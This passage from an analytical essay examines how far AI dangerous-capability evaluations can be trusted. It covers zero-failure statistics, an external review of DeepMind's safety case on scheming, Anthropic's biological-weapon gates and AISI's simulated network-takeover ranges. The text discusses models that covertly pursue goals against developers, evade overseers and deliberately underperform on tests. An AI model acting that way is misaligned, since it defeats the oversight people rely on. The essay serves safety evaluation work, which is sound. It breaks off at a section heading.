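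They propose that regulators halt development when a developer cannot justify its assumptions. They say many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so a strict version of the rule would stop much work on advanced models. They still want developers to run the tests, but not to use the results to argue that a model is safe.

### The statistics of finding nothing

Suppose a model makes n independent attempts at a task and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate:

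upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Evaluators therefore need about 59 failures in a row to exclude a success rate of 5 per cent, and 299 to exclude 1 per cent. The 3/n rule in the discussion of the law firm approximates this formula. Engineers call this reasoning zero-failure testing and often use it for specialised products that are expensive to test, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) explains. Medical researchers use it for complications that have not yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with a classic warning in 1983 that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk.

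A small success rate matters when users can easily try again. At 1 per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is about 95 per cent. This is less of a concern if each attempt takes a lot of time or money, or if the user cannot tell which attempt worked.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, applied such tests to published evaluations. They found that several widely cited reports of a missing capability had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by their policy claims. They also describe a procedure that checks results as they arrive and stops once the evidence is sufficient. The procedure needs up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Testing several capabilities at once requires more trials. With ten capabilities and the usual Bonferroni correction,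 an evaluator would need 528 failures on each, instead of 299, to keep the chance of wrongly clearing any of them at 5 per cent.

Finding no harm is also weak evidence that a system is safer than a slightly worse alternative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares a harm rate of one in a thousand with a rate half as high. Seeing no harm in 520 test prompts is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. Someone who had considered the two rates equally likely should therefore lower the probability of the higher one only from 50 to about 44 per cent. Reducing the ratio to 0.05 would take about 6,000 prompts, none of them producing harm. For rarer harms, 520 prompts would change the probability even less.

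All these figures apply only to the tasks and elicitation that the evaluators used. Suppose a model fails each of ten tasks 30 times. Treating the 300 attempts as independent trials would give an upper bound of 1 per cent on its success rate. But if the question is what share of similar tasks the model could do within 30 attempts, the sample is ten tasks and the upper bound is 26 per cent, even if the ten were chosen at random. More attempts at the same tasks would not lower that bound.

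Published results often leave this distinction unclear. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits zero or near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's was a count of tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's was a count of challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts at each. A "0%" reported without the number of trials or a rounding rule might not mean exactly zero successes. The audit generally used the earliest suitable document from each developer, so it does not show how common these practices are.

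More attempts cannot make up for inadequate elicitation. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and a 10 per cent chance that their set-up would hide the capability if it were there. After a long run of failures, the probability that the model has the capability is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80), or about 2.4 per cent. Another thousand failures with the same set-up would not lower it. The evaluators would have to improve their prompts or tools, or find evidence that the model was not underperforming.

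### One model is a single case

Medical researchers could compare licensing scores with patient deaths across thousands of doctors, but a release test usually covers one model. Like the law firm's one product, the model is a single case however many attempts it makes, so testing it cannot show whether higher scores are associated with more harm.

Pooling models from several developers would help only a little. The sample would still be small, and many of the models would be successive versions of one another, tested with different tools. If none of them has caused the catastrophe in question, evaluators can't calculate a correlation, because the outcome is the same for every model. The correction for range restriction can't help either, because it starts from an observed correlation. Evaluators could gain confidence from a long record of accurate forecasts, but Barnett and Thiergart point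 out that no such record exists and that there may not be many generations of models before one is dangerous.

Evaluators can copy a model, reset it and give it the same task again, which they cannot do with a human candidate. This helps with scoring and generalization, but extrapolation still depends on the argument that the test task is necessary for the harm. Reviewers can examine that argument without waiting for an outcome.

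### DeepMind's argument about scheming

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. It is the engineering counterpart of a validity argument. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026), the practice comes from industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car manufacturing, and has become prominent in the policies of leading AI developers. A safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. A defeater is a reason why a claim might fail despite the evidence.

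In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's intentions. They applied it to Gemini 2.5 Pro, for use inside the company. They argued that a model with such goals would need two capabilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth, the ability to act without overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about its own circumstances and being able to use them. Based on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, they argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two.

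Choosing such general capabilities is reasonable, because even a model that caused harm in a way nobody has foreseen might still need to avoid notice and understand its situation.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of the argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid influencing one another. They then checked the logic, worked out for themselves how severe harm could arise, weighed the evidence and built three arguments against the conclusion. They tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the confirmation bias of people who assess their own work.

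The reviewers' method, Assurance 2.0, is stricter than Kane's. Kane treats validity as a degree of plausibility and lets evaluators accept some assumptions as background knowledge. Assurance 2.0 requires resolving every credible doubt that could change the conclusion. A case with unanswered defeaters is therefore incomplete unless the developer has assessed the remaining risk and explained why it is acceptable. The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument more explicitly than most developers do, which also made the faults easier to find.

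### Twenty defeaters

The review lists 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted in its own paper.

| Part of the argument | New defeaters | Already noted by DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| The overall claim | 1 | 0 |
| Severe harm requires both capabilities | 6 | 5 |
| The model lacks at least one of them | 3 | 5 |

Most of the new defeaters concern necessity, not the test results. The totals are only a rough guide because some entries overlap; the possibility of poor elicitation, for example, appears once for each set of tests. Barrett and colleagues separately checked the argument's format and found seven kinds of fault, including undefined terms, missing assumptions and evidence attached to claims without an explanation of why it supports them.

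The overall claim in DeepMind's diagram, that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was too broad. The paper's text is mostly about severe harm through scheming, and its abstract uses the softer phrase "almost certainly incapable". Taken literally, the diagram's claim also covers misuse and harm that a misaligned model causes without hiding anything, and the evidence addresses neither. The reviewers recommended narrowing the claim, as Kane advised bar examiners to do, or adding arguments that cover the other kinds of harm.

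DeepMind also did not define severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own threshold of more than a billion dollars in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Without these definitions, nobody can say what evidence would count against the claim.

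### "Or" and "and"

Let H stand for severe harm, S for the required level of stealth and A for the required situational awareness. DeepMind's argument is:

H → (S ∧ A)

¬S ∨ ¬A

therefore ¬H

In words, harm requires both capabilities, the model lacks one or the other, and so it cannot cause the harm. The reviewers recommended changing the "or" in the second line to "and", so that DeepMind would have to show the model lacks both capabilities. The guidance they followed discourages "or" arguments because both parts are often needed for enough confidence. They also reasoned that a model with only one of the capabilities might still cause severe harm, for example if its deployment supplies information it could not have worked out itself.

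The "or" is logically valid, because if harm requires both capabilities, showing that one is missing is enough. The recommendation makes sense because the reviewers doubt the first line, which says that harm requires both. If either capability alone could be enough for harm, the first line should be H → (S ∨ A), and the developer has to rule out both.

Even using "and" would not completely repair the argument. Barrett and colleagues also describe accidents, triggered by an employee's mistake, in which stealth and situational awareness both help the model but neither is necessary. No result on tests of these two capabilities could rule out such accidents.

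The choice of word also changes how likely the argument is to fail. Suppose each finding of inability has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and the two errors are independent. If harm requires both capabilities, the "or" argument fails only when both findings are wrong, which happens 1 per cent of the time. An argument that needs both findings to be right fails 19 per cent of the time. But the errors may not be independent, and if poor elicitation would spoil both sets of tests together, the 1 per cent could rise to as much as 10 per cent.

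The change would make little difference to a model that fails both sets of tests, but it would matter for a later model that passes one set and fails the other, since the original argument would still clear that model.

### How strong the evidence was

DeepMind based its claim about stealth on a comparison with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill to sabotage it. DeepMind said threat modelling and examples supported this, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the comparison.

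The reviewers offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused billions of dollars in losses. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike incident clearly counts. Both incidents are good evidence against the broad claim in the diagram, but because they were accidents, they are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about scheming.

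Barrett and colleagues judged each test result by whether it was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show the two capabilities on these tests, but weak support for the claim that it lacks them in the form that would matter in deployment. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests measured essentially the same ability, and only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. DeepMind also tested mainly the model by itself, whereas a deployed system includes tools, memory and instructions, a mismatch Reynolds warned the law firm about.

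A model would need some situational awareness to recognise a test and do badly on purpose. Trusting a low score on a test of situational awareness therefore partly assumes what the test is meant to show. DeepMind acknowledged that a model might deliberately underperform but offered no argument for ruling this out.

The ratings of "moderate" and "weak" are judgments. The reviewers published no probabilities because the numbers would have been highly subjective, and they wrote that the exercise improved their understanding but that its outputs were not directly useful. Their more general objection, which does not depend on the ratings, is that engineers in other safety-critical industries often have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the formula above, showing this by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure.

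### DeepMind's response and later use of the argument

DeepMind took little part in the review. Before the project began, it explained what it meant by the overall claim, and near the end it could comment on a draft. It does not appear to have published a reply.

The reviewers thought the claim was deliberately broad. DeepMind assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. That assumption explains the wording, but it makes the argument partly about control, because an inability claim, as Goemans and colleagues use the term, has to hold without safeguards. DeepMind would then need evidence of how well its oversight works, and the published case gives hardly any.

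DeepMind could fairly object that the reviewers held a research paper to the standard of a deployment decision. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the paper's argument in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the model's documentation cites it. In November 2025, Google used the same argument and tests for Gemini 3 Pro, which solved three of eleven situational-awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. Google reported that the model had not reached the relevant capability level, but said it did not yet link these tests to explicit criteria for accepting risk.

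The argument has since gained a more formal role. On 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review, Google added a capability level for stealth and situational awareness to its framework. A model must now stay below this level and the others to count as an acceptable risk without further assessment.

DeepMind limited its original safety case to the model's immediate successors within four months. Barrett and colleagues object that this period is not tied to anything measurable. During those months, the developer is also working to improve planning and awareness of context to make its products more useful, but the safety case depends on the model lacking these abilities, among others.

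## The gate for biological weapons capability

A developer can make an inability claim only while its model keeps failing the tests. In May 2025, Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4, scored too well to support such a claim, but its results did not show that it was dangerous. Anthropic released the model with safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which its policy requires for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that Claude Opus 4 needed these safeguards, but could not rule it out.

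OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. The company treated the system as "High" in biological and chemical capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The main ASL-3 safeguard against misuse is a set of classifiers. These are separate models that scan users' prompts and Claude's responses and block a narrow range of harmful content. Anthropic also monitors for misuse, pays people who find ways around the classifiers, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

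### What the tests of Claude Opus 4 supported

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, the document of test results released with the model, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A poor result on a rule-out test is supposed to show that a model lacks the capability, and a good result on a rule-in test is supposed to show that the model has it. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually require experiments with people.

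| Test | Line set by Anthropic | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice virology questions with images | The average expert score, 22.1% | Above the line, but so was the previous model |
| Four sets of multiple-choice questions on laboratory work | Human level on all four | Human level or better on three |
| 33 questions on biological weapons, graded by experts | At least as good as experts on 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
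| Two long tasks carried out with software tools | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% and 72%, with five attempts allowed |
| Three days of questioning by biodefence specialists | None | More risk at some steps, but critical errors remained |
| Trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a weapon | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant extra risk | 2.53 times |

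The multiple-choice tests have the fewest scoring problems because each question has a fixed answer. But they support only claims about the model's knowledge. They also can't rule out weapons capability once every new model passes them, as had already happened with the virology questions.

Scoring is harder when experts grade written answers, and Anthropic considered the results on the 33 weapons questions unreliable for this reason. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plan-writing trial, and a change in its marking scheme seems to have affected the results a good deal. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an uplift of 2.1 for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 in a list of published trials. The figure for that model was 1.53 under Deloitte's updated scheme.

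The choice between an average score and a best score can depend on who the attacker is. On a set of questions about unusual but harmless biological engineering, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but it scored 0.81 when graders counted only the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic relied on the average, assuming that an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. That assumption is reasonable for a novice, but an expert might recognise the right answer.

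Generalization was weak in the plan-writing trial, which had only 8 to 10 people in each group. The control group, with internet access but no Claude, scored 25 per cent on average, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. If the control group had averaged 22 per cent, the ratio of the two averages would have been 2.86, above the acceptable line. No model could have reached the upper line, an uplift of five, because a perfect score of 100 per cent was only four times the control group's average. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, was also impossible to meet if it means the difference between the two averages.

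Extrapolation to the real world was weaker still, because writing a plan takes no laboratory skill or materials. Anthropic called such trials substantially weaker proxies for real situations. It was unsure how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the world, so it used a probabilistic model for its best estimate. Specialists helped somewhat, because they could judge whether an error would stop an attacker or only slow one down, which no answer key records. But their report had no fixed threshold, so another panel with the same transcripts might have reached a different conclusion.

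Anthropic made the final decision by judgment rather than by applying a fixed rule to any of these results. An uplift of 2.53 was within Anthropic's own limit, and every participant's plan contained a critical failure, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

### The threat model as a job analysis

New York's teacher tests failed in court because the test makers chose the questions without first listing what teachers do. For a biological gate, the threat model should supply the equivalent list by setting out who might attempt an attack, which steps they would have to complete, and where they would probably get stuck. Content evidence then shows which steps each test covers.

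*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same sequence at Google DeepMind. Threat modelling first identifies the most plausible routes to severe harm, and evaluators then build tasks that they believe represent the capabilities involved. The paper calls it naive to conclude, without further support, that an attacker would fail wherever the evaluators did.

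Outsiders can check little of this for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic did not publish its specific threat models, to avoid making misuse more likely. That is a good reason, but it means that readers of the system card see the list of tests without the list of steps the tests are meant to cover. They therefore cannot compare the two, as Judge Wood did when she compared the teacher test with the evidence of what teachers do.

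The ASL-3 threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but in 2025 Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own. It relied on government institutes for chemical risks and on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for radiological and nuclear ones, which shared only general findings. Anthropic also worded the threshold in two ways in its ASL-3 report. The main text refers to helping people "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, and a footnote refers to helping them with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. Significant help with one stage is enough under the footnote's wording, but a model that helps greatly with planning and fails at a later stage might fall below the threshold in the main text. The two wordings therefore call for different test coverage.

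Most of the specialists Anthropic surveyed thought that tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing laboratory work, is an important barrier, but some thought its importance was overstated. This part of the threat model affects every test, because written tests omit the hardest part of the work if tacit knowledge is the main barrier, while a model that writes good instructions may already remove most of the difficulty if it is a minor one.

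Deloitte and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, advised Anthropic on how attacks might happen. Deloitte also wrote the weapons questions, graded the trial and questioned the model, and SecureBio developed several of the other tests. Few people have the necessary expertise, so some overlap is hard to avoid. But if both organisations had overlooked a route to a weapon, the tests would probably not have covered it either. A better check would have specialists with access to the confidential material write down the steps to a weapon themselves before seeing the tests. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case did something like this by working out for themselves how severe harm could arise.

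Anthropic has allowed closer outside scrutiny of other risks than of biological ones. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published its opinion of the section as first received, a second opinion on planned changes, and an account of how the two differed. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a September 2026 model, found no disclosed third-party check of the company's conclusion on biology. It does mention a SecureBio report on one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports.

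### A trial in a laboratory

Researchers can test the extrapolation from written answers by putting people in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. In one group, 76 people could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers.

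From June to August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five laboratory tasks. Three of these formed a core sequence modelled on producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

Four of the 77 people in the group with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models that greatly reduce a novice's chances of success and with models that more than double them.

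The trial had been designed for much higher success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, or about 14 and 31 people. Because so few people succeeded, it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the sequence, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results were more favourable to the language models. In the cell culture task, 53 people with models succeeded, compared with 42 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between tasks. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task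 about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The gain did not clearly accumulate across tasks, since their estimate of the ratio for the whole core sequence was 1.32.

The pooled estimate is more informative than a comparison of four people with five, but it deserves less confidence than a planned analysis would. It also assumes that the five tasks are similar enough for their results to provide evidence about a sixth.

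Participants' accounts suggest why good test scores might not lead to success in the laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because a video shows what careful work looks like. In one task the models often gave wrong recommendations, which a novice would struggle to notice. People who used the models more did no better in the cell culture task.

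Models outscored experts on virology questions, but novices with those models gained little in the laboratory. The trial is evidence against inferring a large uplift for beginners from an expert-level score. It does not show that the knowledge tests are invalid, because it could not measure how well scores predict uplift. Participants could switch freely between models, and the trial produced one combined effect. Measuring how well scores predict uplift would take several models with different scores, each used by its own group of people.

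The laboratory result also does not clearly contradict Anthropic's plan-writing trial. Claude Opus 4 was among the models available to the laboratory participants, and its ratio of 2.53 in Anthropic's trial falls just inside the laboratory study's interval. The ratios also measure different things, since Anthropic's trial compares scores for written plans and the laboratory study compares chances of finishing a practical task.

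The trial provides weaker evidence about models released in 2026, which may make fewer of the errors that held participants back. It provides almost no evidence about experts, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. It also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one project, so even the participants who finished had not shown that they could carry out a real attack. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

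### Choosing the safer error

Anthropic's "cannot rule out" rule, which belongs to the decision inference, allowed it to decide about Claude Opus 4 without settling the extrapolation. Under this rule, when tests leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer acts as if it has, because unnecessary safeguards do less harm than missing ones.

The reasoning can be written as a comparison of expected costs. Safeguards are worth applying if:

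q × e × H > C

Safeguards are worth applying when q × e × H is greater than C, where q is the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, H is the expected harm if such a model is released without safeguards, e is the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C is their cost. Suppose H is a thousand times C and the safeguards would prevent half the harm. They are then worth applying whenever q is above 0.2 per cent. Evidence that leaves q anywhere between 5 and 60 per cent is very poor evidence about the model, but it is good enough for this decision because the whole range is above that threshold.

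The rule works less well for more expensive measures. If the measure were to withhold the model altogether, and the harm prevented were only four times the cost, the developer should withhold it only if q is above 25 per cent. The range of 5 to 60 per cent includes that threshold, so it would no longer be enough to make the decision, and the weak extrapolation would again be a problem.

The safeguard classifiers block some legitimate requests and need extra computing power, and researchers who want an exemption have to go through vetting. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it designed the classifiers for broad coverage so that it could launch sooner, and left improving their precision until later. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers the classifiers goes to an older model.

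Applying safeguards as a precaution also weakens the incentive to find out whether they were necessary. In May 2025 Anthropic was still studying whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and said it might return to the lower level. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that once safeguards are in place it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold, since less depends on the answer. That is a sensible use of staff time for one release, but over several releases it leaves the extrapolation as uncertain as it was at the start.

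The decision also depends on the safeguards working and being switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The classifiers contributed nothing to e for that traffic, however careful the decision to require them had been. This does not show that anybody misused the models.

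Critics can object that nothing could show the rule to be wrong. A long period without attacks would not refute it, and after an attack the developer could say that it was right to worry. Reports of misuse are the closest thing to outcome data, but they do not settle the question either. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases involving Claude and biological research that could aid weapons development, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Such cases make it more plausible that some users would seek dangerous help. But they include only the people Anthropic caught, and we can't tell from them what those people would have achieved with or without the model.

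The objection is right that outcomes are unlikely to refute the rule, but the rule did separate one model from another. On the day Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, it cleared the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, whose users had an uplift of 1.70 in the plan-writing trial, for release at the lower level. That clearance was an inability claim and depends on the assumptions such claims need. The rule has some content because it can give either answer. It loses that content as models pass all the rule-out tests, because a developer can't rule anything out without a test that a model can fail. Developers could partly answer the objection by stating in advance which findings would lead them to remove the safeguards, and then running the studies.

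### Known weapons and novel ones

By 2026 Anthropic had replaced the ASL-3 capability threshold with two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon with that potential.

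In June 2026 Anthropic again applied the "cannot rule out" rule and treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, while admitting that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes that threshold. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

The evidence for the CB-2 finding came largely from small groups of people using the model. Specialists found it fast and broad in its knowledge, but weak at generating open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors. In one trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. In another, five teams of three worked on catastrophic scenarios.

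An exercise on protecting crops from a hypothetical disease gave the strongest sign of CB-2 capability. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to develop a strategy. Two of the three pairs without a specialist in plant disease outperformed all three pairs that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

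Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If the two kinds of team were equal, the generalists would take the top two places one time in five, so the result is consistent with that interpretation but not strong evidence for it. No team worked without AI, so the exercise could not measure how much the model contributed to performance. The time saved is the graders' estimate. The harmless defensive task is a proxy for weapons work, and the judgment that the two are similar again depends on expert opinion.

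Expert judgment therefore had to reconcile evidence that pointed in different directions, and the result depended heavily on how the threshold was worded. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams developing novel weapons and materially increase their chances of success. That did not count as crossing CB-2, because the threshold depends on whether the model replaces world-class experts, not on how much it helps teams that already have some. Anthropic had evidence that the model does not replace those experts, but not that it adds little danger.

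Anthropic acted on the wider concern anyway. Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of the model, came with new classifiers that restrict advanced biology, and vetted users could apply for access to the full capabilities. Anthropic kept its existing security controls, though it thought a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected model, for instance by stealing the weights.

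The finding also matters for other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, based its overall conclusion partly on the model being no more capable than an earlier one that Anthropic had already assessed. This saves a lot of testing, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over. It also assumes that a model that is weaker overall is not stronger at any of the steps that matter.

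In September Anthropic released two successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They are again one model with two levels of safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes limits on biology and cybersecurity tasks in the general version. Anthropic again found that the model did not cross CB-2. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed that this was likely on the public evidence, but objected that the finding relied on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

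The reviewers also suspected poor elicitation in an automated test that compares the model with human specialists at modelling biological sequences. The model was allowed one million tokens (the units of text it reads and writes), worth about $50, while the specialists had two to three hours, worth roughly $150 to $250 each hour. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They recommended giving the model a larger allowance and publishing how its score changes.

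### Testing a proxy on safe tasks

The extrapolation relies so heavily on expert opinion because nobody can compare a proxy score with success at the real task. As a partial substitute for that comparison, Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing how well a proxy predicts performance on other safe tasks that resemble the dangerous one.

In the paper's example, experts rate each task on 18 features, such as the expertise, fields of knowledge and tools it requires. A formula converts the ratings for two tasks into a similarity score. Researchers then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks and estimate how similar two tasks must be before uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. If a proxy predicts uplift within that range, there would be some reason to trust it for less similar tasks.

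The required accuracy is not yet settled. The main text suggests that a proxy should explain at least 25 per cent of the variation in results on new tasks, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The appendix sets a lower threshold, a correlation of 0.25, which would explain about 6 per cent of the variation.

Vaccaro and colleagues give a worked example in which two biosecurity tasks have a similarity of 0.78 and the proxy has an 88 per cent chance of being valid. They chose the numbers for illustration, and the result should not reassure anyone. If the other numbers stayed the same, a proxy with a similarity of zero would still have a 68 per cent chance of being valid.

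The procedure requires measuring uplift on the target task, which nobody may do when the target is a weapon. Researchers can therefore test predictions only between safe tasks, and must assume that the pattern holds for dangerous ones. The worked example shows where that assumption is most likely to fail. The two tasks get nearly the same ratings for knowledge and reasoning, and differ most on the features that describe risk, such as how much damage could follow. Any safe proxy will tend to differ from its target in this way. If those features affect how people work, for example because an attacker has to avoid attention while buying materials, accurate predictions between safe tasks will overstate how well the proxy predicts uplift on the weapon task.

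The proposal would still improve on asking specialists whether a proxy looks realistic, because a proxy could fail the test. If plan-writing scores did not predict who succeeds at harmless laboratory work, developers would have little reason to think the scores predict success with a weapon. The harmless work could be the tasks from the trial by Hong and colleagues, with several models in place of one mixed group.

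The main obstacle is the number of people and the amount of time a trial needs. The trial occupied 153 people for eight weeks and still could not reliably detect a doubling of the odds. Vaccaro and colleagues want safety studies to have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, and suggest a fivefold uplift as an example. They would also require anyone claiming safety to show that the effect lies within a limit set in advance, since a non-significant difference is not enough. By that standard, the pooled laboratory estimate would rule out a fivefold uplift, but not a twofold one, on a typical task for the novices and models tested.

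To avoid a new trial for every release, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using data from earlier models to predict a model's uplift from its benchmark scores. By May 2025, Anthropic's plan-writing trial had produced comparable figures of 1.53, 1.70 and 2.53 for three models. Three results from one company are too few to estimate how each of several benchmarks relates to uplift. The prediction would also be least reliable when a developer would most need it, for a model more capable than any in the data.

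## The gate for cyberattack capability

Breaking into a copy of a computer network or a web browser hurts nobody, so evaluators of cyberattack capability can often test something much closer to the real task than evaluators of biological risk, who have to use harmless stand-ins. Inferring real-world capability from the test results therefore takes less extrapolation than in biology. It still takes some, because most tests leave out the people and software that a real organisation usually has to stop an attack.

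### A simulated company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploration to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, so an attempt that stops halfway still earns a score (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

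Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

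Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. For 3 completions in 10, the exact 95 per cent interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. With a true success rate of 7 per cent, three or more completions would happen only about one time in forty, and three or fewer would be equally rare with a true rate of 65 per cent. For 6 in 10, the interval is 26 to 88 per cent. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 37 per cent of the time, so these counts alone are not enough to show that the newer one is better.

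The width of the interval matters less when the question is whether the model can finish at all, since one genuine completion shows that it can. At a success rate of only 7 per cent, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker would also know which attempt had worked, unlike a novice choosing among a model's answers about biology. Success in at least one of several attempts is therefore often the more relevant measure here.

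None of these intervals applies to other networks. AISI has only two ranges, so it leaves them out of its estimates of how fast cyber capability is growing. Elicitation was also incomplete, since scores were still rising at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems. In May the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. An inability claim based on the April result would have held for only a few weeks, even though no new model was released in that time.

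### What a defended network would add

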